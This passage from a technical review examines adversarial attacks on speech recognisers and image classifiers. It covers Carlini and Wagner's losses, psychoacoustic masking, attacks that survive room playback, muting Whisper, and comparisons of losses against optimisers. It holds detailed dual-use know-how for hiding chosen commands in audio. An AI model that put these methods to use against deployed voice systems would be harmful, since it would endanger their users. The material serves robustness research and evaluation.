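The second stage lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB. Carlini and Wagner also tried more unusual targets:

| Task | Mean distortion |
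|---|---|
| Random phrase, CTC loss only | −31 dB |
| Random phrase, both stages | −38 dB |
| As many characters as frames (50 per second) | −18 dB |
| A phrase from a clip of classical music | −20 dB |
| Silence | below −45 dB |

To have the audio transcribed as silence, the attack targets any sequence of blanks and spaces. In each frame, the corrected margin is the highest output for any letter minus the higher of the outputs for the blank and the space, or zero if that difference is negative. The printed formula again has the subtraction reversed. This loss doesn't require a fixed alignment, because either symbol is acceptable in any frame. Carlini and Wagner report that it works slightly better than using the CTC loss with an empty target phrase.

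### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

A reduction of 7 dB makes the perturbation's peak about 2.2 times lower. Carlini and Wagner credit the loss function, and describe the result as a smaller version of the threefold difference they had claimed for images. But in the image experiments, cross-entropy had come within about 25% of the logit margin for random targets, so the gain for speech is much larger. Speech may benefit more from a cut-off because the CTC loss keeps driving changes in hundreds of frames at once. However, the second stage changed more than the loss, so the loss may not account for the whole reduction.

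The second stage began where the first had finished, so it had extra optimisation steps. A second stage with the old loss might also have found smaller perturbations, especially since the first stage stops after at most 5,000 steps. The separate weights could have helped as well, and a CTC loss has no obvious place for them because it scores the phrase as a whole.

The goal also became easier, because Carlini and Wagner guarantee the second stage's results only against greedy decoding. When they used beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original phrase but didn't match it exactly, so they would count as failures by the paper's own standard. In the two-frame example, if the target is silence, the blank is the most probable symbol in both frames and the margin loss is zero, yet beam search outputs "a".

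Fixing the alignment, by contrast, may make the perturbation larger than necessary. The closest adversarial example may have a different alignment from the one the first stage found, and the second stage can't switch to it. A margin loss that allowed the alignment to change might therefore reduce the distortion below −38 dB.

A fair test would continue with the CTC loss from the same starting point, for the same number of steps and against the same greedy decoder. Carlini and Wagner do not report one. Their experiment with 50 characters per second allowed an even simpler comparison. A phrase with as many characters as there are frames has only one alignment, so the CTC loss becomes a sum of cross-entropies, one per frame. Comparing this sum with the margin loss would have isolated the effect of the cut-off, but they report only the result for the margin loss.

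They ran the attack with Adam and mention no other optimiser, so the drop from −31 to −38 dB can't show whether the loss matters more than the optimiser.

Several later studies use the name "Carlini and Wagner attack" for a version with a single recognition loss. Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020), in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, minimise the CTC loss under a peak limit that they gradually tighten. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, add an L2 penalty to the loss and adjust its weight. Neither description includes the margin stage, so the distances reported in such studies don't include any improvement from it.

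Later work supports the attack's high success rate more than it supports the explanation for its gain. Markert and colleagues ran Carlini's code on a newer version of DeepSpeech, in English and in German, for 1,000 steps per recording. In three of their experiments, each with 40 attacks per language, every attack succeeded. In a fourth, where the target was 50% longer than the original sentence, one attack failed in each language.

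### Single-step attacks

Carlini and Wagner also tested the fast gradient sign method on speech, taking its single step on the CTC loss. They plot the loss along the direction of that step and along the straight line to an adversarial example found by their attack. Near the original recording, the loss falls faster in the gradient sign direction, but it soon levels off far above the value at which the transcript changes. Along the line to the adversarial example, the loss keeps falling until the attack succeeds.

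They conclude that the linearity that makes single-step attacks work on images doesn't hold for speech. They blame the preprocessing, which converts the waveform into frequencies, and the recurrent network, which passes its state through many frames. The plot is good evidence that the gradient at the original recording doesn't point to the target phrase. It is weaker evidence that sound differs from images, because the task is also harder. A one-step image attack usually has to change one label, whereas this one has to get dozens of characters right at once.

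One step can be enough when the attacker will accept any wrong transcript. Carlini and Wagner say so, though iterative attacks needed less distortion. Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, raised a recogniser's word error rate from 18.6% to 89.9% with a single step. They changed the recogniser's input features rather than the waveform, so it is unclear how loud an equivalent sound would be. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, used single-step and weak iterative attacks to degrade transcripts and a stronger attack to produce a chosen phrase.

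This is also the closest Carlini and Wagner come to comparing optimisers on speech. Both attacks use the same loss, but only the iterative one reaches the target.

### Newer recognisers that use CTC

A result on DeepSpeech may not carry over to other recognisers. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared attacks on several architectures and found that the attacks' relative strengths varied considerably from one architecture to another.

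Attacks still use the CTC loss, because some newer recognisers produce one set of probabilities per frame. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked one of these, wav2vec 2.0, by training a second network to generate perturbations that maximise the CTC loss of the correct transcript. This network uses only the first few seconds of a recording and a language model's guess at what comes next. Perturbations with a hundredth of the energy of the speech they covered raised the word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%.

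The generator also beat projected gradient descent, although that attack had access to the whole recording. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence of how useful the predicted text is. The result also suggests that their projected gradient descent was weak. An attacker with the whole recording could have used the generator's perturbation, so projected gradient descent missed a better perturbation within the budget.

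Another option is to ignore the transcript. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses two untargeted losses, the CTC loss and the mean squared change in the network's last hidden layer, under the same L2 budget. The hidden-layer loss needs neither alignments nor a decoder, but it cannot be used to target a particular phrase.

### Recognisers that write one token at a time

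Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has no alignments to sum over. An encoder processes the recording, and a decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token's probability depends on the recording and on the tokens before it. The usual targeted loss is a sum of cross-entropies:

loss = −Σ log P(target token k, given the recording and target tokens 1 to k − 1).

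The attack gives the decoder the target's earlier tokens, even if it would have chosen different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and it makes the loss easy to compute. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses teacher forcing and adds up the loss over several output languages.

The recogniser's architecture largely determines which of the two losses an attack uses. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes an attack on Lingvo, a recogniser that outputs one token at a time and is trained with cross-entropy. When Jayashankar and colleagues adapted the attack to DeepSpeech, they replaced cross-entropy with CTC loss and had to make the optimiser's steps ten times smaller.

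Teacher-forced cross-entropy can be lower for a failed attack than for a successful one. Suppose the target has three tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Greedy decoding outputs the target, since each token has more than half the probability, and the loss is 1.53. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.99 and 0.99, and a rival first token has probability 0.5. The loss is only 0.94, but the decoder picks the rival, and the two high probabilities no longer apply because they assume the target's first token.

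A margin loss on each token would rank these two cases correctly, and it would be simpler than for CTC because there is no alignment to fix. With greedy decoding, the recogniser outputs the target exactly when each target token scores highest given the target tokens before it. The attacks on Whisper described below nevertheless use cross-entropy and adjust which tokens it covers or how much weight each one gets.

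Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that the plain targeted attack worked poorly on Whisper and that the first token was especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight. In a ten-token sentence, the first token then gets 2/11 of the total weight and each other token gets 1/11. Like Carlini and Wagner's separate weights, this gives the difficult part of the sentence more weight without raising c for the whole sentence.

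They tested the attack on 17 recordings with one fixed target sentence. It succeeded on 76% to 100% of the recordings for the four English-only models and on 53% to 82% for the five multilingual ones. Each recording changes the rate by about six percentage points. They give no success rates for equal weights, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The distances are also hard to interpret. Olivier and Raj say an attack succeeds only if its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the recording with that of the perturbation, is above 30 dB. Yet the mean for the largest model is 26.6 dB, which is impossible if every success passed that test. The attack also lowers its peak limit by 30% after each success, but at most eight times. Eight reductions correspond to a ratio of about 40 dB on average, and the smallest English-only model has a mean of 41.3 dB, so the attack may often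 have stopped on that model because it had used up its reductions. In that case, the true minimum distance is smaller.

Kürzinger and colleagues attacked a recogniser that combines CTC with a token-by-token decoder, computing the cross-entropy loss over a short window of tokens instead of the whole sentence. They reasoned that an error at one token can cause errors in the tokens after it, and that a loss summed over the whole sentence might spread the perturbation too thinly. Another version of the attack slides the window along the sentence, scales the gradient from each position to the same size and adds the gradients.

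On a test sentence about Peter Piper, the sliding window caused a character error rate of 54.3%, compared with 41.3% for the CTC loss and 34.8% for an equal mixture of the two. Mixing also weakened a fixed-window attack on another sentence, where the error rate fell from 50.0% to 31.8%. Each comparison uses a single sentence, and the paper has no results for the usual sum of cross-entropy over the whole sentence, so it doesn't show that windows are better than that sum.

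### Attacking one decision that controls the sentence

Some attacks on Whisper avoid having to score a sentence. *Muting Whisper* (2024) adds a 0.64-second sound to the start of a recording, which makes Whisper output nothing. Transcription ends when Whisper produces an end-of-text token, so the attack only has to make that token come first. The loss is the negative log probability of that token, which is ordinary targeted cross-entropy for one label.

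Olivier and Raj similarly attacked Whisper's language detector, which is a classifier. They used 30 steps of projected gradient descent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 45 dB to make it detect the wrong language. The word error rate of one multilingual model then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.) The targeted attack on whole sentences took up to 2,000 steps.

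According to *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), recent attacks on Whisper have moved from perturbations optimised for each recording to universal sounds that work on many recordings. A universal sound has to work on average, so unlike a minimum perturbation, it is a poor measure of how close any one recording is to the decision boundary.

The recogniser's design seems to affect whether a universal sound exists. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) found universal sounds that produce a chosen transcript for two types of recogniser whose decoders take earlier output into account, but not for CTC models. A plausible reason is that no single frame in a CTC model controls the rest of the sentence, so the attack has to change the output at many separate frames in every recording.

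Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested whether a less strict loss would make the muting attack stronger. Instead of requiring the end-of-text token to come first, their loss rewards a high probability for it at any of the first few positions. They trained one sound with each loss on two small Whisper models and measured how often the transcript was empty:

| Model | End-of-text token first | End-of-text token within the first few |
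|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 80.4% | 97.9% |
| small.en | 94.8% | 22.5% |

The looser loss did better on tiny.en and far worse on the other model, where Wong and Shen say training had not converged. Most of their results come from single runs, and the strict loss reaches 93.3% on tiny.en elsewhere in the paper, so much of the apparent gain there could be variation between runs. In the same set of results, the looser loss on small.en has 99.5% empty transcripts and an average length of 123 tokens, which can't both be right.

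## What should count as a small change to a sound?

Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech keeps the perturbation's peak low, at −38 dB on average, but people can still hear perturbations of this kind. In a listening test, people reported noise 66% of the time in clips made with that attack, compared with 19% for unaltered recordings (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*).

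The peak is a poor guide to what people hear, partly because hearing is more sensitive at some frequencies than at others. A standard formula gives the level of the quietest audible tone as about 23 dB at 100 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz. These decibels measure sound pressure against a fixed reference, not against the recording's peak. A tone at 3,300 Hz is therefore audible at about a 25th of the amplitude required at 100 Hz. Loud sounds also hide, or mask, quieter ones at nearby frequencies. A peak limit allows the same amplitude everywhere, including in pauses, where there is little sound to mask the change.

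### Masking thresholds

A recording's masking threshold gives, for each moment and frequency, the loudest added sound that people should be unable to hear. MP3 compression uses such thresholds to decide what it can discard. Qin and colleagues compute theirs in five steps:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, each starting 512 samples after the previous one. At 16,000 samples per second, a window lasts 128 milliseconds.
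2. Use a Fourier transform to find the power at each frequency, and shift the scale so that the strongest frequency is at 96 dB. This level is an assumption, since a file doesn't determine how loudly someone will play it.
3. Find the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that are audible in silence and are the strongest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands, within which sounds interfere with each other most.
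4. Calculate how much each masker hides at the frequencies around it.
5. Add the powers of these individual thresholds to the threshold of hearing in silence.

If the only masker is a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, the formulas give a threshold of about 62 dB at that frequency, 46 dB one Bark higher (about 1,165 Hz) and 35 dB one Bark lower (about 850 Hz). Without the masker, a 3 dB tone would be audible at 1,165 Hz. Masking extends further upwards in frequency than downwards, and the difference grows with the masker's loudness.

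Noise-like sounds mask more than pure tones do. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, which makes the threshold cautious.

### Penalising only the audible part

Qin and colleagues attack Lingvo in two stages, because they found it hard to hide a large perturbation below the threshold while changing the transcript. The first stage takes 1,000 gradient-sign steps on the cross-entropy of the target sentence, while limiting the perturbation's peak. The limit starts at 2,000, or about 6% of the largest value a 16-bit recording can hold. Every ten steps, the attack checks the transcript and, if it matches the target, lowers the limit to 80% of the perturbation's current peak.

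The second stage drops the peak limit and minimises

cross-entropy(x + δ, target) + α · average over k of max(0, p(k) − θ(k)),

where p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k and θ(k) is the original recording's masking threshold there. The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, the attack multiplies α by 1.2 if the transcript matches the target. Every 50 steps, it multiplies α by 0.8 if it doesn't. The attack checks for failure less often to give the optimiser time to recover. This stage runs for 4,000 steps.

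Like the later image attacks, this one adjusts a weight during a single run. Its distance term is zero for every perturbation below the threshold, so the optimiser keeps lowering the cross-entropy rather than searching for the smallest inaudible perturbation. In Carlini and Wagner's image attack, by contrast, the loss is zero once the target class has the highest score, and the optimiser keeps shrinking the perturbation.

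Qin and colleagues' implementation also differs from the formula: it compares powers instead of decibels because gradients through the logarithm were unstable. The penalty for exceeding a 40 dB threshold by 3 dB is then 100 times the penalty for exceeding a 20 dB threshold by the same amount. The penalty is therefore weak at frequencies where the threshold is low, which may leave some audible noise there.

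The attack produced the exact target for all 1,000 recordings tested, with targets about as long as the original sentences. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without an error. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to perturbations that stop speech synthesisers from cloning a person's voice.

### Building the thresholds into the gradient

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) uses masking thresholds without adding a penalty to the loss. The attack targets Kaldi, a speech recogniser in which a neural network estimates the probability of each speech sound in each frame and a separate search finds the most likely words. It first uses Kaldi's alignment tool to fit the target sentence to the recording, then minimises the cross-entropy for that alignment.

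At every step it calculates how much room is left at each time and frequency:

room = masking threshold − perturbation level + λ.

The tolerance λ lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels. The attack adds λ to the threshold and subtracts the perturbation's level. It sets negative results to zero, rescales the rest to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient by these values and by a rescaled copy of the threshold. With a threshold of 40 dB and λ = 0, a perturbation of 30 dB can still grow, but at 45 dB its gradient is zero.

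This slows the growth of audible noise but does nothing to remove it. With Qin and colleagues' penalty, the gradient pushes a component at 45 dB back down, whereas here it stays where it is. Changes at one frequency can also spill into neighbouring ones. These were the results on speech after 500 steps:

| Tolerance λ | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
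| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

(The printed definition of the last column has its sign reversed, so it would measure the room left under the threshold.) Even with λ = 0 the average excess is above zero, and at λ = 20 dB it rises to 6.46 dB after 1,000 steps. Strict thresholds slow the attack but do not make it impossible. With up to 5,000 steps, at most 9 of 100 attacks failed at any of the three tolerances tested, including zero. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) still limits perturbations with a gate based on masking thresholds, using tolerances from 0 to 40 dB.

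### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to wear headphones. Each person answered 20 questions of one type, and the researchers excluded three people who got obvious questions wrong.

| Question | Unaltered recording | Qin and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise in this clip? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
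| Which of two clips is more natural? (chose the original over the attack) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes, compared with the original) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The masked perturbations pass the first test, since the difference between 23% and 19% is not statistically significant. They do worse in direct comparison. If listeners who noticed a difference always chose the original and everyone else guessed, a score of 66% would mean that about a third noticed. The same calculation gives nearly two thirds for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

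An online listening study can make an attack seem harder to hear than it is. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out that researchers can't control the hearing or equipment of Mechanical Turk workers, and argues that claims of imperceptibility must be tested in a soundproof room with controlled headphones.

Schönherr and colleagues ran two kinds of listening test. In one, 22 people typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% on original recordings and 12.61% on attacked ones, and nobody recognised the hidden sentence. This shows that the attack doesn't make speech harder to understand, but not that it is inaudible. In the other, 30 people rated sound quality from 0 to 100, and the researchers excluded three for failing the test's built-in checks. Listeners rated attacks that used masking thresholds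 significantly higher than attacks that didn't, but usually rated the original recording higher still.

Other tests measure whether people can recognise the hidden words. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) told listeners that a clip contained a voice and gave them eight phrases to choose from. For five of the six clips, only one or two of the 25 listeners chose the right phrase, though people may still have noticed the noise.

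In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that remove background noise, making their output unintelligible. They lowered every threshold by 12 dB because listeners had still detected earlier masked attacks. They also included temporal masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones just before and after it. In a small test, audio and multimedia experts heard two clips and said which one matched a third. The noise was generally imperceptible, though results varied between listeners and clips. Producing a chosen sentence is harder than making speech unintelligible, so an attack with that goal might not succeed within such strict limits.

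Their optimiser also differs. It uses projected gradient descent with a perceptual constraint, cutting the perturbation back to the threshold at every time and frequency after each gradient step. This worked better than Qin and colleagues' approach of adjusting a weight on the penalty.

*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) tested attacks on detectors of artificially generated singing with 20 musically trained listeners and 300 clips, half over headphones and half over loudspeakers. According to the paper, masking hid the perturbations.

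### Does the signal-to-noise ratio still matter?

Olivier and Raj left Qin and colleagues' masking-based attack out of their robustness results. They argue that it changes how listeners perceive the noise but doesn't improve on the signal-to-noise ratio of Carlini and Wagner's attack, so masking offers no advantage if that ratio is the measure of robustness.

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, provide the best evidence on this point, because they ran the same attack on DeepSpeech with and without a perceptual term. They weight the perturbation's power at each frequency by 10^(−0.06θ), where θ is the masking threshold in decibels. This weighting penalises power at a frequency with a 20 dB threshold about 63 times as heavily as the same power at a frequency with a 50 dB threshold. With the target phrase "open the door", both versions succeeded on all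 100 recordings.

The perceptual term lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbation had about 2.4 times as much energy. But the recordings' PESQ score, an automatic estimate of how good speech sounds, rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale with a maximum of 4.5. Szurley and Kolter explain that an unweighted attack spreads its energy across the spectrum, while a weighted one concentrates it where the recording masks it.

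A small example shows why both numbers can move this way. Suppose an attack succeeds when its changes at two frequencies add up to 1. The lowest-energy solution is 0.5 at each, with an energy of 0.5. If masking makes power at the second frequency count a ninth as much, the solution with the lowest weighted energy is 0.1 at the first frequency and 0.9 at the second. Its energy is 0.82, which is 64% higher than that of the equal split, but its weighted energy is 64% lower, at 0.10 instead of 0.28.

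The two attacks therefore minimise different quantities, so a worse signal-to-noise ratio doesn't mean that the perceptual attack failed. In Schönherr and colleagues' experiments, the ratio even improved, from 15.88 dB without thresholds to 21.76 dB with a tolerance of 20 dB. But their version without thresholds didn't limit the size of the perturbation, so almost any restriction would have raised the ratio.

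Szurley and Kolter present PESQ as a replacement for listening tests, but this overstates what PESQ can show about audibility. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) used 25 human listeners because technical measures alone can't determine how perceptible an attack is.

Olivier and Raj's objection is stronger when the purpose is to compare recognisers. An attack that stops at the masking threshold shows whether an inaudible perturbation exists, but not how close the recording is to the decision boundary. An evaluator could get a measure of distance by lowering all the thresholds together until the attack fails. A recogniser that resists the attack at 12 dB below the masking threshold, but not at 6 dB below, would then count as less robust than one that still resists at 6 dB below.

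The thresholds can also be used to defend a recogniser, by keeping it from using sounds that people can't hear. *Dompteur* (2021) restricted a recogniser in this way and used a listening test to compare attacks on it with masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi. Attacks were still possible, but the restriction forced the perturbations into the audible range.

### Surviving playback in a room

So far the recogniser has received the file directly. If a loudspeaker plays the file instead, the microphone also picks up echoes. The room impulse response is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. Convolving a recording with this response adds up the delayed and weakened copies of the sound that reach the microphone.

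In simulated rooms, neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor Qin and colleagues' masked ones produced the target sentence. Qin and colleagues therefore minimise the average loss over many random rooms, sampling a new room at each gradient step. They first lower the peak limit while testing the attack in one random room at a time. They then raise the limit by a fixed amount and count the attack as successful only if it works in all of ten random rooms.

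The limit has to rise because every added room is another condition to satisfy. Suppose an attack needs a total effect of 1 from two frequencies, but one room lets through only the first frequency and another only the second. In either room alone, a change of 1 at the frequency that gets through is enough. To work in both rooms, the attack needs a change of 1 at each frequency, which increases its L2 length from 1 to 1.41. A minimum perturbation also lies on the decision boundary, so even a slight echo can make the attack fail.

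With the limit raised by 300, the attack produced the exact target 63% of the time in simulated rooms that it had not used before. Raising it by 400 increased this to 65%. Adding the masking penalty lowered it to about 50%, and on 19% of the recordings the attack lost its robustness to rooms altogether. Masking also no longer hid the noise. Listeners reported noise 83% of the time, compared with 100% without masking and 6% for the original recordings. (The figure for originals was 19% in the earlier test. Qin and colleagues think that hearing obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise.)

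Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, played attacks on Kaldi through a loudspeaker in real rooms. They also averaged over simulated rooms, and varied how many samples of each room's response they included. They made 20 adversarial examples per setting, left out those too distorted to play, and played each of the others five times. In a room where sound takes 0.42 seconds to fade by 60 dB, the number of examples that produced a perfect transcript was:

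| Length of simulated response | Successes without thresholds | Signal-to-noise ratio | Successes with thresholds | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 samples | 5 of 20 | 7.6 dB | 0 of 20 | 11.5 dB |
| 1,024 samples | 5 of 20 | 7.7 dB | 0 of 20 | 10.4 dB |
| 8,192 samples | 2 of 20 | 3.2 dB | 2 of 20 | 5.5 dB |

The signal-to-noise ratios are averages over short segments. At 3.2 dB, the perturbation typically has about half the energy of the original sound, so modelling longer echoes required much more noise. Modelling them didn't increase the number of perfect transcripts in this room. But in a more reverberant room, where sound takes 0.65 seconds to fade, only the longest response produced any perfect transcripts, again 2 of 20.

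Schönherr and colleagues also report that attacks designed for generic rooms clearly outperform those adapted to the actual room. The word error rates support this, but each kind of attack produced six perfect transcripts across speech, music and birdsong.

Other physical tests are less demanding. Szurley and Kolter played their attacks in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs echoes, so they mainly tested the effects of the loudspeaker, the microphone and background noise. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) combines a masking penalty with random time shifts, and tests the attack with a portable speaker and a laptop's built-in microphone.

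## Does the loss matter more than the optimiser?

Most of the attacks described so far changed both the loss and the optimiser, so their results don't show which change helped. The claim to test is that, given enough iterations, replacing the loss alters the result more than replacing the optimiser. The condition about iterations matters because, in the penalty formulation, the loss helps determine where the minimum is, while the optimiser only determines whether the search gets there and how quickly. If every optimiser found the global minimum, the claim would be true almost by definition.

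Carlini and Wagner report that standard gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam all produced solutions of identical quality, although Adam converged much faster. They give no table for this comparison and don't say which loss, dataset or step sizes they used. They probably ran the optimisers for many iterations, since their attacks used 10,000 at each value of c. Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. An evaluator who can run only 100 iterations may see differences between optimisers that longer runs would hide.

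The word "optimiser" also covers four separate choices:

- the update rule, which turns gradients into a direction (plain gradient descent, momentum or Adam);
- the step schedule, which sets the length of each step;
- the starting point;
- constraint handling, which keeps the image valid and, in a fixed-budget attack, within the budget.

Carlini and Wagner's remark is about the update rule only.

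### Auto-PGD and the DLR loss

Projected gradient descent traditionally uses a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified both as causes of failure and proposed a replacement for each.

Auto-PGD replaces the fixed step size with a schedule that depends on progress. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far. Each update also includes momentum, weighting the new step by 75% and the previous movement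 by 25%.

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. For true class y, the attack maximises

DLR = −(Z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

If the logits are (10, 8, 2) and the true class is the first, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/800 = −0.25, and any other positive factor also leaves the loss unchanged. Cross-entropy changes with the scale of the logits, which is why the enlarged logits of a distilled network can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero.

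The targeted version puts the gap between the true class and the target in the numerator and replaces the third-highest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Without that replacement, a target that ranked third would give a loss of −1 regardless of the logits' values, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

Any advantage that DLR has over the plain logit margin in L-infinity Auto-PGD must come from DLR's denominator, which changes the direction of the gradient, rather than from scale invariance. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, and its checks depend only on whether the loss has risen. Multiplying the logits by 100 therefore leaves its path unchanged with either loss, unless the numbers become too large or small to represent.

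### Separating the loss from the step schedule

Croce and Hein tested three losses with Auto-PGD and with six versions of projected gradient descent (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). They ran every combination on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, using 100 iterations and five restarts. The table gives the average accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The fixed-step row uses momentum and a step of ε/4, which most often did best among the six versions.

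| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step, with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowers accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 percentage points, while replacing the fixed step lowers it by 0.8 to 1.9, so the loss matters more than the optimiser on these averages.

Three of the 43 networks account for about three quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and the logit margin under Auto-PGD. On the other 40, the average gap is about 1.2 points, and cross-entropy is the stronger loss on at least a dozen networks. Changing the loss shifts the result by a median of about 0.8 points in either direction, compared with about 0.3 for changing the step schedule.

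Individual networks show how much the answer can vary. These are results for projected gradient descent without momentum on four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Cross-entropy, step ε/10 | Cross-entropy, step 2ε | DLR, step ε/10 | DLR, step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.9% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 48.1% |
| Defence with a claimed accuracy of 31.4% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Defence with a claimed accuracy of 32.3% | 17.0% | 4.4% | 22.2% | 4.9% |
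| Defence with a claimed accuracy of 66.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 54.8% | 35.2% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the loss and the step size each change accuracy by less than 2 points. Only the loss matters on the defence with a claimed accuracy of 31.4%, while the step size matters far more than the loss on the defence with a claimed accuracy of 32.3%. Both matter on the defence with a claimed accuracy of 66.9%. Changing one at a time from the same starting combination lowers its accuracy by 15 and 9 points, but changing both together lowers it by 34.

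Croce and Hein suggest that some defences distort the loss so badly that ordinary gradient steps fail, and that a very large step then works better because it acts as an informed random search. Most of the networks where Auto-PGD did worse than a fixed step had defences of this kind.

Momentum made the least difference. With cross-entropy and a step of ε/4, it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points on most CIFAR-10 networks and by up to 1.2 points on MNIST. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding about update rules, even with only 100 iterations.

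Extra iterations don't necessarily make up for a poor step schedule. Croce and Hein ran projected gradient descent with momentum on four adversarially trained networks for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes. The loss levelled off early and never reached Auto-PGD's value, although the resulting differences in accuracy were often small.

Under L2, the choice of loss made little difference. On five CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 attacks, Auto-PGD's results with the three losses were within 0.6 points of each other, and cross-entropy was the strongest on four of the five. None of these networks seems to mask its gradients, so the main reason for avoiding cross-entropy doesn't apply.

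The choice of target class is also part of the loss, and it had a larger effect than the schedule on most networks. Croce and Hein compared untargeted DLR, run from five starting points, with targeted DLR, run once for each of nine wrong classes. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, it typically lowered accuracy by almost 3 points more than the untargeted version. It also used 900 iterations rather than 500, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

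### Tuning the Fast Minimum-Norm attack

Those experiments used fixed budgets. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, ran a similar comparison with a minimum-perturbation attack, FMN, under L-infinity. They combined three losses (cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR) with four optimisers:

- gradient descent with a cosine schedule;
- gradient descent with a schedule that shortens the step when the loss stops improving;
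- Adam;
- AdaMax, a variant of Adam.

Bayesian optimisation tuned the step size, momentum and other settings for each of the 12 combinations, separately on each network. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. The 32 trials for each combination took about 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, compared with 7.5 seconds for one attack.

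All 12 networks were adversarially trained, nine on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Mura and colleagues publish only the three best combinations for each network.

On CIFAR-10, the best combination included DLR for all nine networks, and DLR accounted for 22 of the 27 places in the top three. If the loss made no difference, we would expect about nine. The best combination used gradient descent with the cosine schedule on six networks, Adam on two, and gradient descent with the other schedule on one.

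The margins were small, however. On four networks, a different loss also reached the top three, with a median perturbation 0.3% to 0.6% longer than the winner's. On the other five, the best rival loss ranked below third, so its median perturbation was at least 0.6% longer than the winner's on one network and at least 2.7% longer on another. The median perturbation differed by 0.2% to 1.8% between gradient descent and an Adam-type optimiser. With every combination tuned, the loss and the update rule therefore had effects of roughly similar size, although DLR ranked first more consistently than any optimiser.

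The best loss depended on the network. On ImageNet, the logit margin gave the shortest perturbations on a Swin transformer and on one of two ConvNeXt networks. The best DLR combination gave perturbations 5.5% longer on the Swin transformer and 0.8% longer on that ConvNeXt network. The winning combination on the ConvNeXt network used the largest step size and momentum that the search allowed, so a wider search might have changed the order.

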